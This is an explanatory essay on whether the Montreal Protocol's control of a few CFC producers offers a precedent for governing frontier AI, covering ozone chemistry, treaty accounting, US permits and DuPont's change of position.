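# The Montreal Protocol as a precedent for governing AI through its few producers

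## What the ozone treaty did and why it is compared with AI

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty that governments adopted on 16 September 1987. Under it, countries have ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, and of several related compounds. Every country has joined. It is often called the "most successful ever environmental treaty", as in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a news item from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather and climate.

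A handful of companies make the most capable AI systems, just as a handful once made most of the world's CFCs. Some writers on AI policy therefore cite the Montreal Protocol as proof that governments could control AI if they chose to. Others answer that ozone was an unusually easy problem, so solving it is weak evidence about harder ones. Which side is right depends a good deal on what the treaty required, how fast, and what it achieved.

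### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, most are barely toxic, and they react with almost nothing, so from the 1930s onwards manufacturers found more and more uses for them: cooling refrigerators and air conditioners, propelling aerosol sprays, expanding insulating foam, and cleaning electronics.

The same stability makes them dangerous. In the lower atmosphere, as NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* describes, CFCs circulate for decades without degrading. Eventually they reach the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the planet's ozone, and there ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A cycle of two reactions follows:

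Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom (Cl) takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃). In the second, that oxygen atom joins a free one (O), which releases the chlorine. Together, the reactions turn one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen (O₂). The chlorine atom can repeat this cycle thousands of times before another reaction binds it, so a very small quantity of CFC can destroy a great deal of ozone. The loss matters because ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage DNA in plants and animals and cause more skin cancer in people.

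Ozone destruction runs much faster over Antarctica because of the cold. In winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex circles the continent and traps frigid air, in which thin clouds form. According to NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, chlorine and bromine (which comes from related chemicals) interact with the cloud particles in ways that allow them to destroy ozone. When sunlight returns in the southern spring, much of the ozone overhead disappears within weeks. Scientists call the result the ozone hole, though some ozone always remains. They draw its edge where the amount overhead falls below 220 Dobson units. That much ozone would form a layer 2.2 millimetres thick at ordinary ground-level temperature and pressure.

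### From a hypothesis to a phase-out

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* arguing that CFCs would release chlorine in the stratosphere that would destroy ozone. They based this prediction on chemistry, as nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden restricted CFCs in aerosol cans over the next few years, while most other countries did little.

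International action began in March 1985 with the Vienna Convention, which recognised ozone depletion as a global problem (WMO, 2025). The Convention committed its members to cooperate on research and share data, but it set no limit on any chemical. Two months later, British Antarctic Survey scientists used ground measurements from Halley Research Station to report that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring. Satellite data showed thinning on a continental scale. In NASA's record, the lowest ozone value was 194 Dobson units in 1979 and 124 in 1985.

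In 1987, negotiators in Montreal agreed to a freeze on CFCs followed by two cuts, all measured against each country's 1986 level. They weighted each CFC by its ozone-depletion potential, which is the amount of ozone a kilogram of it destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs. They reached this agreement before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. The aircraft measurements that convinced most researchers came out in the following weeks and months. Later meetings in London and Copenhagen tightened the schedule.

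| Meeting | Main limits on CFCs in industrialised countries, relative to 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from mid-1989, cut of 20% from mid-1993, cut of 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | Cut of 50% from 1995, cut of 85% from 1997, full phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Cut of 75% from 1994, full phase-out by the start of 1996 |

Developing countries had longer to comply. The London and Copenhagen amendments extended the controls to more chemicals, including HCFCs, which replaced CFCs but still destroy some ozone.

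People who cite the Montreal Protocol as a success usually mean the 1987 treaty together with its later revisions. In 1987 governments promised to halve CFCs. These gases stay in the air for decades, so emitting them at half the old rate would still have raised chlorine levels, and the treaty as first signed would not have saved the ozone layer. In 1990 governments committed to phasing out CFCs entirely, and in 1992 they set the deadline that industrialised countries actually worked to. An explanation of the treaty's success therefore has to cover why governments tightened it as well as why they signed it.

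### What came of it

Meg Seki, the head of the treaty's secretariat, told a meeting of its members in Kigali in November 2026 that 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The figure comes from an opening address, but it is close to the "almost 99%" that The Week's *What healing of the ozone layer means for climate crisis* took from the UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022. Both figures cover only the production and use that the treaty controls, which excludes, for instance, what factories consume as raw material for other products.

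The atmosphere itself is recovering far more slowly. WMO reports an estimate that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen only about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared, after peaking around 2000. The 2022 assessment projects that, if current policies stay in place, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world. The UN's scientists revise these dates every four years, and the next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), a radio news report, gives a somewhat later date for the Antarctic hole's recovery, "by the 2070s", but doesn't name the study behind it.

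The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the treaty's effect. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, with a peak ozone loss of 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 9.6 million square miles over the peak season. The treaty was still working, and NOAA attributes the difference to an unusually large and powerful polar vortex. The treaty's effect shows when the hole is compared with the one that would otherwise have formed. Paul Newman, an atmospheric scientist quoted by NOAA, estimates that with the chemical levels of 2000 the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger.

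### The argument from precedent

The comparison with AI needs three terms.

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program, analyse documents and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. Unlike CFC-12, which is the same molecule today as in 1987, a model that counts as frontier this year may be ordinary in two years.

*Compute* is the processing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. To train a model, a developer passes enormous amounts of data through it and gradually adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of chips running for months. Answering users' requests also takes compute, but the trained model is a file that anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run.

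A *chokepoint* is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the later stages. The usual example is the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government that can limit where those machines go can limit who makes advanced chips and, indirectly, who trains frontier models.

With these terms the argument from precedent is short:

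1. A few firms in a few countries made nearly all CFCs.
2. Because the producers were few, governments could control CFCs.
3. A few firms make frontier AI.
4. Therefore governments could control frontier AI.

In September 2024, Tom Dlal posted a short note for Ozone Day on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where AI risk is a frequent subject. The note praised the Protocol as one of the greatest examples of international cooperation to date. A commenter replied that ozone had been "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", citing "heavily concentrated industry, very few production plants, technological substitution being very easy". The commenter thought it was a mistake to treat the Protocol as an encouraging sign for climate change, biosecurity or AI, which they considered much harder problems.

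A commenter in the thread granted some of this ("Sure, but it still required a joint decision and international cooperation") but argued that the first reason applies to AI too. "AI is also a heavily concentrated industry", the commenter wrote, with only a handful of labs at the frontier, all in the same country. Pausing them "for a little while at least" was possible, and "it wouldn't actually be that hard". The commenter added that a pause might not be a good idea and might not solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

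Both sides accept that CFC production was concentrated, but they disagree about what else mattered. The sceptic's parenthesis includes easy substitution, and the reply does not address what users of frontier AI would use instead. However, the reply also proposes much less than the treaty delivered. Refrigerator makers could not give up CFCs permanently without another refrigerant, while AI users would only have to go without a newer model for six months. Substitutes may matter less for a short pause than for a permanent ban. The argument's conclusion therefore needs to define "control", because a precedent for one kind may not apply to another.

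The sceptic's case also has a weakness, because the commenter's judgement that ozone "turned out to be" easy was made with decades of hindsight. The problem does not seem to have looked simple to everyone at the time. The Protocol came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, several of the main producing countries resisted strong limits, and the first agreement required only a 50% cut in CFCs. Still, the features that made the problem easy may have been there all along, whether or not the negotiators knew it, and those features are what matter for the comparison with AI.

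The argument therefore depends on what "because" means in the second premise. If concentration was enough on its own to make control feasible, the argument holds, provided that AI is also concentrated at a point governments can reach. If concentration helped only in combination with cheap substitutes or willing producers, the fact that AI also has few producers is little evidence that it can be controlled. The CFC case alone cannot show which reading is right, because all the helpful features were present together.

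The harms to be controlled also differ. CFCs did one kind of harm to the ozone layer, by a known mechanism, and instruments could measure it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, sort the risks of AI by three causes: people who use it to do harm, systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and the cumulative effects of AI on economies and institutions. They add that many real risks combine several of these. A cap on training new models would address some of these risks more directly than others, and would do very little about the misuse of models already in circulation.

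Grey and Segerie also list what they call risk amplifiers, two of which bear directly on the precedent. Competitive races create pressure to release systems before adequate safety testing, and coordination failures "prevent collective action even when everyone agrees on the problem". Having few producers makes an agreement easier to negotiate and police, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to want one. A few firms or countries in a close race may want an agreement less than a larger group of producers with little chance of winning would.

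Whether the ozone treaty is a good precedent therefore depends on four questions. First, how concentrated was CFC production, and is frontier AI concentrated in the same way? Second, did CFC producers come to accept limits because they expected to profit from them, as the change of position by DuPont, the largest producer, might suggest? Would AI firms also profit from limits? Third, did substitutes for CFCs already exist when governments signed the treaty, or did the prospect of a ban lead to their development? What could replace a frontier model? Fourth, why did states join when each could have kept making or using CFCs while the others protected the ozone layer for everyone? Would the same reasons persuade governments that see AI as a source of economic and military advantage?

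## How few firms made CFCs and how the treaty controlled their output

The argument from precedent begins with the claim that a few firms in a few countries made nearly all CFCs. The best known is DuPont, the American chemical company that sold CFCs as Freon. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's study of its strategy on CFC regulation, *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

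DuPont led the world CFC market with a quarter share. If it had closed all its plants in 1975, three quarters of the world's capacity would have kept running, and its rivals would have had a strong incentive to expand. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when American consumers and then the US government turned against CFC aerosols, while European firms went on selling CFCs for them. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that US manufacturers lost 20% of the global market as a result.

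World output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell after 1974 but had nearly recovered by 1987. Companies that reported to the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade body, made 812,522 tonnes in 1974, less than 600,000 in 1982 and 806,476 in 1987, according to *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989), a report that the Pacific Northwest Laboratory prepared for the US Department of Energy. Neither the leading firm nor the leading country could have ended CFC production alone.

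### The American market and the world market

The American market was much more concentrated than the world's. While the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was deciding how the United States would keep to its treaty limits, staff economists at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, sent it their advice. Their *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988) counted five domestic producers and listed the share of the US market that EPA had allotted to each supplier, based on 1986 figures.

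| Supplier of CFCs | Share of US allotments |
|---|---|
| DuPont | 45.9% |
| Allied-Signal | 24.4% |
| Pennwalt | 12.6% |
| Kaiser Chemical | 9.1% |
| Racon | 4.4% |
| Eight foreign suppliers together | 3.6% |

The economists summarised these shares with the Herfindahl index, which squares each firm's percentage share and adds the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. CFCs scored 2,958, the same as a market split equally among 3.4 firms. The treaty also covers halons, the bromine compounds in some fire extinguishers. Their market scored 3,648, and DuPont and Great Lakes Chemical held 83% of it.

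McDonald names seven American producers, while the FTC's economists counted five. The two extra firms are Great Lakes, which the economists listed only among halon suppliers, and ICI Americas, which they classed as foreign.

The best worldwide figures are again those that companies reported to their trade association. They cover CFC-11 and CFC-12, which made up about four fifths of all CFC production. The shares below are calculated from the tonnages McDonald gives for 1986.

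| Where the reporting firms produced | Thousand tonnes, 1986 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| European Economic Community (EEC) | 372 | 49.7% |
| United States | 238 | 31.8% |
| Elsewhere | 139 | 18.6% |
| Total | 749 | 100% |

Japan alone reported about 73,000 tonnes for that year, which would be just over half of the output from elsewhere. The figures omit the Soviet Union and China, whose producers did not report, so the true shares of the EEC and the United States were somewhat lower, though it is hard to say by how much. The most recent Soviet figures in McDonald's report are estimates for 1975, when the country used about 38,500 tonnes of the two chemicals, and McDonald thought that use had probably grown since. Industry statisticians left China out of an early-1980s estimate that UNEP, the UN's environment agency, keeps on file. Lacking firm data, they also assumed that the rest of Eastern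 Europe made 15% as much as the Soviet Union.

Judging by these numbers, DuPont's position also seems to have weakened by the time of the treaty. If its share of American CFC production roughly matched its share of the American allotments, its US plants made around 15% of reported world output in 1986 (46% of 32%). This estimate is rough because the allotments reflect what firms supplied to the home market and include other CFCs. It also excludes any plants DuPont had abroad.

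The number of CFC producers in the world depends on which firms are counted. Maxwell and Briscoe write of "fewer than half a dozen major producers", but The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* names eight that agreed to share information from toxicity tests on one possible replacement: DuPont, Akzo, Allied-Signal, Atochem, Daikin, ISC Chemicals, Pennwalt and Solvay. Adding Kaiser, Racon and the large British producer ICI, which are not on that list, gives at least eleven firms, before counting any in the Soviet Union, China or India.

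Seidel, Ye and Andersen (2015), in *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol*, used data that governments submitted for 1986 and found CFC plants in 22 countries, nine of them developing countries. But larger plants in the developed countries made roughly 95% of the world's output.

CFC production was concentrated even though Seidel and colleagues describe the process as relatively simple, and small plants were scattered around the world. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's advantage over its rivals came from its scale, and CFCs cost so much to transport relative to their price that firms built plants near large markets. Newcomers could still enter the market. McDonald reports, for example, that Formosa Plastics planned to start making CFCs in Taiwan in 1989. Between 1986 and 1987, reported output grew by 36% outside the EEC and the United States, and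 by less than 2% within them.

A treaty binds governments, so the number of governments that had to agree mattered as much as the number of firms. The EEC, which could join the treaty as a single party, and the United States together had jurisdiction over 81% of reported output in 1986. Negotiators took this concentration into account when they set the conditions for the treaty to take effect. At least eleven countries had to ratify it and together account for two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. A few large economies were enough to reach that share, which small economies could not reach without them.

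### Why governments regulated the producers

According to McDonald, less than 2% of CFCs escape during production, and most emissions come from use, testing and disposal. To control emissions directly, a government would have had to monitor aerosol fillers, foam makers, electronics factories, repair shops and scrapyards. McDonald says negotiators controlled production and trade instead because users were "widely dispersed" and extremely difficult to monitor.

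In *An Assessment of the Economic Costs of Alternative Regulatory Strategies*, a paper from the UK's Department of Trade and Industry for a UNEP workshop in Washington, Ambler (1986) compared five ways to restrict CFCs a year before the treaty. Governments could cap production capacity, cap total consumption, tax emissions, ban particular uses, or require the best available equipment for limiting leaks. Ambler argued that enforcement is generally cheapest where producers are few, which favoured a cap on the CFC industry over rules for its many customers. Ambler also argued that large firms could adapt to regulation more easily than small ones.

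Besides being cheap to enforce, a cap limits the total, whereas a ban on one use lets other uses grow. A ban may even encourage that growth for a while, as producers cut prices to replace lost customers. Maxwell and Briscoe describe how, by the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in CFC use that followed the American aerosol ban of the 1970s.

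A cap on the total, by contrast, raises the price until demand fits the supply, and customers give up the uses they value least. Ambler compares the two approaches using a CFC with two uses, one half as large as the other. To cut the total by a third, a government could ban the smaller use entirely, or it could cut the supply by a third and let the price rise for everyone. The second option costs less because both groups of customers give up what is easiest to replace, and the smaller group keeps what it needs most.

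The FTC's economists cite EPA estimates that detailed engineering rules for producers and users would have cost firms $227 million in the first phase and $122 million a year afterwards. EPA estimated that permit or fee schemes would have cost firms at most $1.9 million to set up and between $1 million and $23.6 million a year to run.

A cap also suited countries that used CFCs for different things. Aerosols took more than half of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that the EEC used in 1986, so it could have met a 50% cut in those chemicals by giving up aerosols alone. The United States had already banned most aerosol uses and had to cut other uses instead. In Japan, nearly half of all CFCs went into cleaning, mostly of electronic parts. No single list of banned uses would have been fair to all three, but a percentage cut let each government choose which uses to cut. McDonald warned that the same percentage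 would still be harder for some to meet, because European firms would have more time than American ones to find replacements for the harder uses.

Regulating production reduces emissions slowly. A refrigerator or a block of insulating foam can hold its CFCs for decades, so emissions continue long after production stops, as Ambler noted in 1986. The treaty's limits applied to future production, not to the bank, which is the stock of chemicals already in equipment, foam and storage.

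### How the treaty counts

The treaty limits production and consumption, and gives both words a precise meaning. Production is the amount made minus any amount destroyed by a technology that the member countries have approved. Consumption is then:

consumption = production + imports − exports

This formula measures supply rather than use. A drum of CFC-12 sitting in a warehouse counts as consumed because somebody made or imported it and nobody exported it. Officials therefore need figures from factories and customs, but don't need to know who the final users are.

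The limits apply to weighted totals. Each chemical's tonnage is multiplied by its ozone-depletion potential, and the results are added up within each of two groups, one for CFCs and one for halons. For CFCs the sum, which Nangle (1989), in *Stratospheric Ozone*, writes out in full, is:

(1.0 × CFC-11) + (1.0 × CFC-12) + (0.8 × CFC-113) + (1.0 × CFC-114) + (0.6 × CFC-115)

Suppose a country made 100,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 50,000 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986. The CFC-12 counts in full, and the CFC-113 counts as 40,000 tonnes (50,000 × 0.8), for a total of 140,000. A 50% cut leaves an allowance of 70,000 weighted tonnes, which the country can use for any mix of CFCs. It could halve its output of both chemicals, make 70,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and no CFC-113, or make 87,500 tonnes of CFC-113 and no CFC-12. All three choices would do the same damage to the ozone layer, to the extent that the weights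 are accurate.

Suppose the country also exported 30,000 tonnes of its CFC-12 in 1986 and imported nothing. Its consumption was then 110,000 weighted tonnes, and a 50% cut reduces that to 55,000. Because both limits apply, the country may still make 70,000 weighted tonnes, but only if it exports at least 15,000 of them.

The treaty limits both production and consumption, and each limit covers a gap the other would leave. The EEC exported about 30% of its CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986. If the treaty had limited only consumption, European plants could have made as much as they liked for export to countries outside it. A limit on production alone would have let exporters keep supplying their customers at home and leave importing countries with most of the shortage. Ambler expected the two kinds of limit to have much the same effect if all countries adopted them or if members stopped trading with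 non-members, and the treaty does restrict that trade.

This example leaves out halons because the treaty counts them separately from CFCs. Halon-1301 has a weight of 10, so in a common pool a country could have given up one tonne of it and made ten more tonnes of CFC-12. The 1987 text required governments only to freeze halons at the 1986 level from 1992.

The choice of 1986 as the base year was deliberate. As Nangle explains, a later year would have given countries a reason to raise output during the negotiations in order to earn a larger allowance. The treaty made some exceptions:

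- A country could add the output of plants that were already under construction or under contract when the treaty was adopted, if it finished them by the end of 1990 and its consumption stayed below 0.5 kilograms a head. This would have allowed the Soviet Union to count the expansion in its five-year plan.
- Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms a head could delay each step by ten years.
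- Producers elsewhere could exceed their limits in order to supply developing countries that had joined. The extra amount was 10% of 1986 production at first, and 15% once the 50% cut applied. The imaginary country above could therefore make up to 21,000 weighted tonnes more for this purpose.

The rule that subtracts destroyed chemicals from production also gave governments a reason to develop new ways of destroying them. Japan set up a committee on destruction methods in 1989, and researchers there worked on methods including incineration and water under extreme heat and pressure. McDonald saw this as an attempt to earn credits that would let Japan keep more CFCs for its own use and for export.

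The accounting covered only the chemicals on the treaty's list, which at first omitted carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two solvents that also destroy ozone. It also excluded CFCs inside finished products, so a country that imported refrigerators containing CFC-12 did not count that gas as consumption. The short list kept the counting simple, but members had to keep extending it, which they could do by a two-thirds vote.

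### Moving production and reporting it

National limits can be wasteful when plants differ in size and cost, because a country that must halve its output may end up running a half-empty factory. The treaty therefore let governments transfer production rights for what it called "industrial rationalization". A country that had made less than 25,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could transfer rights to another country or receive them from one, as long as the two stayed within their combined limits. After a 50% cut, for instance, a country that had made 20,000 tonnes could close its only plant and let a neighbour make the remaining 10,000. American officials expected that US plants might supply Canadian users in this way if small Canadian plants closed. Because the EEC counted as one party, its members could also pool their consumption limits.

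Transfers helped companies with plants in several countries by letting them move production to their most efficient plants. This probably made the industry even more concentrated. Which plant produced a given tonne made no difference to the ozone layer.

Each country had to submit figures for 1986 within three months of joining. After that, it had to report within nine months of the end of each year how much of each chemical it had made, destroyed, imported and exported. Maxwell and Briscoe note that DuPont had already helped to develop a reliable system for collecting production data through the trade association, which is easier when there are few companies to ask.

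Outsiders could not check the results. The reports went to UNEP in Nairobi, which, according to McDonald, held them "in absolute confidence". Secrecy may have mattered more because there were few producers, since if a country had only one CFC company, the national total would reveal that company's output. The arrangement also depended on governments to report honestly and to know what their factories were doing. This was reasonable to expect for large plants in rich countries, but small plants could be easier to hide, as later illegal production showed.

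### The American permits

The treaty left each government to choose how to meet its limits. In the United States, EPA used its existing powers under the Clean Air Act, without a special law from Congress. It began by ordering everyone who had made, imported or exported the listed chemicals to report their 1986 quantities by 13 January 1988. Importers also had to give the date, port and country of origin of each shipment.

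EPA then compared several ways to bring the total down. It worried that a fee on CFCs might not reduce output enough, because users could just pay it. Bans and equipment rules for particular industries would have let other uses grow, as Ambler had pointed out. An auction of permits would have capped the total, but EPA doubted that it had the legal power to raise money that way, although the Department of Justice thought it did.

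EPA gave free permits to the five domestic producers and about ten importers. One kind of permit allowed a firm to make the chemicals, and another allowed it to sell them for use in the United States. Each firm received permits in proportion to its 1986 business, and could sell them to others but not save them for a later year. EPA could carry out a cut just by scaling down the permits. DuPont's allotment for the US market was 139.4 million kilograms, which would fall to 111.5 million at the treaty's 80% stage and 69.7 million at the 50% stage.

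US compliance thus depended on the accounts of about fifteen firms, which the US rule names. In the copy of the rule on the website CustomsMobile, the starting allowances for CFC-11 include 32.1 million kilograms for DuPont, 22.7 million for Allied-Signal and 21.7 million for Elf Atochem North America. By 1989, the French company Atochem had bought Racon, and Atochem's parent was bidding for Pennwalt.

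The FTC's economists supported tradable permits but objected to giving them away. A cut in supply raises the price of CFCs, which makes permits valuable, so firms would spend money lobbying for larger shares of free ones. The economists recommended an auction, which would let the Treasury collect that value. They rejected the argument that producers needed the money to develop substitutes, reasoning that investors would fund a substitute that promised to be profitable whether or not the company had received a windfall.

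The economists also saw a danger in the concentration that made the scheme easy to run. A firm with nearly half of the permits might gain by leaving some unused. If, for example, selling 10% less raised the price by 20%, the firm would take in 8% more revenue and save on production costs. Concentration could also slow innovation. The firms most likely to invent a good substitute for CFCs also held the most permits, and those permits would lose value as the substitute reduced demand for CFCs. The economists thought that competition between the producers would limit this problem, since none could be sure that a rival would hold back. They still urged EPA to consider keeping the power to take permits away from firms that hoarded them.

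These objections concern prices and the pace of invention. They don't show that the permits would have failed to protect ozone, since a company that hoards permits makes less CFC. Ambler had reached a similar view in 1986, arguing that monopoly or collusion in the permit market might impose extra costs on the economy but would not make the limit less effective. Ambler also thought that cornering the market would earn too little to justify the expense. The FTC's economists took the risk more seriously, and their figures on market shares give some reason for concern. But if limits could raise producers' profits, that may also have made the producers less hostile to them.

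American production fell to almost nothing. UNEP's *US Production of Group I CFCs* gives the totals for the five CFCs in the original treaty, in tonnes weighted by ozone-depletion potential.

| Year | US production (weighted tonnes) | Relative to 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 311,021 | 100% |
| 1989 | 320,436 | 103% |
| 1990 | 199,697 | 64% |
| 1992 | 152,730 | 49% |
| 1994 | 78,208 | 25% |
| 1995 | 34,728 | 11% |
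| 1996 | 676 | 0.2% |

In 1994, when the tighter schedule from Copenhagen required a 75% cut, production was almost exactly at the limit. By the 1996 phase-out deadline, it had nearly stopped. One would expect this if the government knew every producer and could hold each to a limit.

The treaty's limits alone cannot explain the earlier years, when American production fell far below them. In 1990 the treaty only capped production at its 1986 level, but American firms made 36% less than that. By 1992 they had more than halved their output, six years before the 1987 text would have required it. Producers and their customers may have been preparing for stricter limits, or they may have had their own reasons to give up CFCs early.

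## Why DuPont and its rivals came to accept limits

DuPont opposed further limits on CFCs until the autumn of 1986. It then backed an international cap, and eighteen months later announced it would stop making CFCs. By 1989 the other major producers had also accepted a phase-out. They may have accepted limits because they expected to profit from them, in which case the treaty had an advantage that regulators usually can't count on. Or they may have given way to new evidence or the threat of tougher laws, which could happen in other industries too.

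### A promise and a lost market

In 1974, after Molina and Rowland published their paper, DuPont's vice president Raymond McCarthy told Congress that the idea of CFCs destroying ozone was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990). In June 1975, DuPont said in a *New York Times* advertisement that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some of these chemicals endangered health by depleting ozone, but it left itself to judge which evidence was reputable. Greenpeace quotes the advertisement in a hostile case study, *Du Pont*.

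Meanwhile, it asked for a delay of two or three years. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont and other chemical companies put $3–5 million into academic research on the theory, while a DuPont spokesman warned that CFC-related businesses employed more than 200,000 Americans.

Consumers and their suppliers began turning away from CFC aerosols before the government banned them. In 1975 SC Johnson, which makes household products, dropped CFCs from its aerosols worldwide. Other large companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. American aerosols had released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973. By 1977 the figure had fallen to about 300 million, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

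Most of this decline came before the federal ban, which EPA and two other agencies ordered in March 1978. Companies had to stop making most CFC aerosols by mid-December, with exceptions for certain medicines and insecticides (*Chlorofluorocarbon phaseout begins*). EPA (1993) credited the ban with eliminating nearly half of American CFC consumption, which seems too generous because aerosol emissions had already dropped by about 40% before the ban began.

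The plants that had supplied the aerosol makers now had far too few customers. DuPont lost about a third of its CFC business, according to Smith (1998), who studied the ethics of the company's strategy using a Harvard Business School case. Smith reports that list prices fell 20% after inflation, but Maxwell and Briscoe found that real prices stayed flat for more than a decade. In both accounts the business earned very little. Smith puts its after-tax operating income at 1.6% of sales in 1974–79 and 3% in the early 1980s.

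Because ICI and Atochem had kept their European aerosol customers, DuPont argued from then on that any further controls should be international.

### Resistance in the early 1980s

In 1980 EPA proposed to extend its controls to other uses of CFCs. DuPont responded by helping to set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group that included both makers and users of CFCs. According to the journalist Eugene Linden (1993), in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield*, a few giant chemical companies had limited influence in Congress, but the group was effective because every district had small businesses that depended on CFCs. Senator John Chafee remembered "a parade of CFC users" telling him what limits would do to their refrigeration businesses.

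The political pressure eased after Ronald Reagan's election in November 1980, and DuPont nearly stopped its research on substitutes. Linden puts the company's spending on that research in the late 1970s at about $15 million, while the political scientist Robert Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts it at $70 million. Smith's figure of $3–4 million a year is much closer to Linden's.

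DuPont also told scientists and officials that the CFC market was "mature". This mattered because forecasts of ozone loss depended on forecasts of sales, and at constant output the predicted loss was small. But production grew roughly 7% a year after the 1982 recession. In March 1986, EPA officials confronted the industry with three independent studies predicting further growth. DuPont's managers told Linden that they had not known until that year that the market would grow. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who had believed the industry's assurances, later accused it of lying.

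### From a cap to a phase-out

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joseph Steed and Mack McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario and concluded that production should stay at its existing level. Senior managers agreed. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont then waited for the Alliance to change its position before announcing its own change in September.

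In its September statement, DuPont still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger. It argued for a limit because scientists could not yet say how much growth was safe and might need decades to find out. The statement did not mention the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont wanted governments to act together, through a protocol to the Vienna Convention, because of "significant trade and economic equity questions". It also said that it could introduce substitutes in volume within about five years if it had an incentive to do so. That December, Montague (1986), in *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*, reported that a company spokesman had given a simpler explanation, citing new findings that CFCs destroyed ozone and the 40% drop in ozone over the South Pole.

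The treaty's 50% cut went well beyond the freeze DuPont had suggested. The company supported the cut but saw no need for more. On 22 February 1988, three senators wrote to remind DuPont of its promise from the 1970s. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the promise stood but that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

Eleven days later, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that the ozone layer had thinned over the northern hemisphere. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* gives the loss as 2.3% between 1969 and 1986. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. It set no date at first, but later set a target of the end of the century. DuPont officials said that the senators' letter had played no part. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making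 Ozone Killers* reported that when they toured the Senate that day to explain the new policy, they left out Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

### How a limit could pay

One explanation for these changes is that DuPont expected to earn more from substitutes than it had from CFCs. CFC-11 and CFC-12 were commodities, so large buyers could demand discounts from any supplier. Maxwell and Briscoe describe how DuPont planned to replace them with specialised chemicals made in smaller quantities and sold at higher prices. These required difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so small producers could not easily follow. The large companies also planned to specialise in different compounds, which would limit competition between them.

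Maxwell and Briscoe report projections that the substitutes would cost 5 to 10 times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12. According to the economist Eugénie Dugoua, Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone treaty, put the figure at 2 to 5 times.

Customers would not pay the higher prices of substitutes while they could still buy CFCs. Heckert later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". A limit on CFCs would remove the cheaper choice, and most customers could then afford the substitutes because the chemical was a small part of the cost of what they sold. If the coolant made up 1% of the cost of a refrigerator, a fivefold increase in its price would add 4% to that cost.

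An invented example shows how a company could sell less and earn more. Suppose it sells 100 units of CFC a year at a price of 1 and keeps 0.05 on each, which gives a profit of 5. After a ban it sells only 40 units of a substitute, because some customers find other methods and the rest waste less. Its profit stays the same if the margin on each unit, *m*, satisfies

40 × *m* = 100 × 0.05, so *m* = 0.125

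If the substitute sells for 5, the company matches its old profit with a 2.5% profit margin. With a 10% margin, it earns 0.5 per unit and 20 in total, four times its old profit.

But new plants cost money. If they add 10 a year in costs, the margin on the 40 units must cover 15 instead of 5, so the break-even margin rises to 0.375.

| Price of the substitute (CFC = 1) | Break-even margin, no plant costs | Break-even margin, plant costs of 10 a year |
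|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3% of price | 18.8% of price |
| 5 | 2.5% of price | 7.5% of price |
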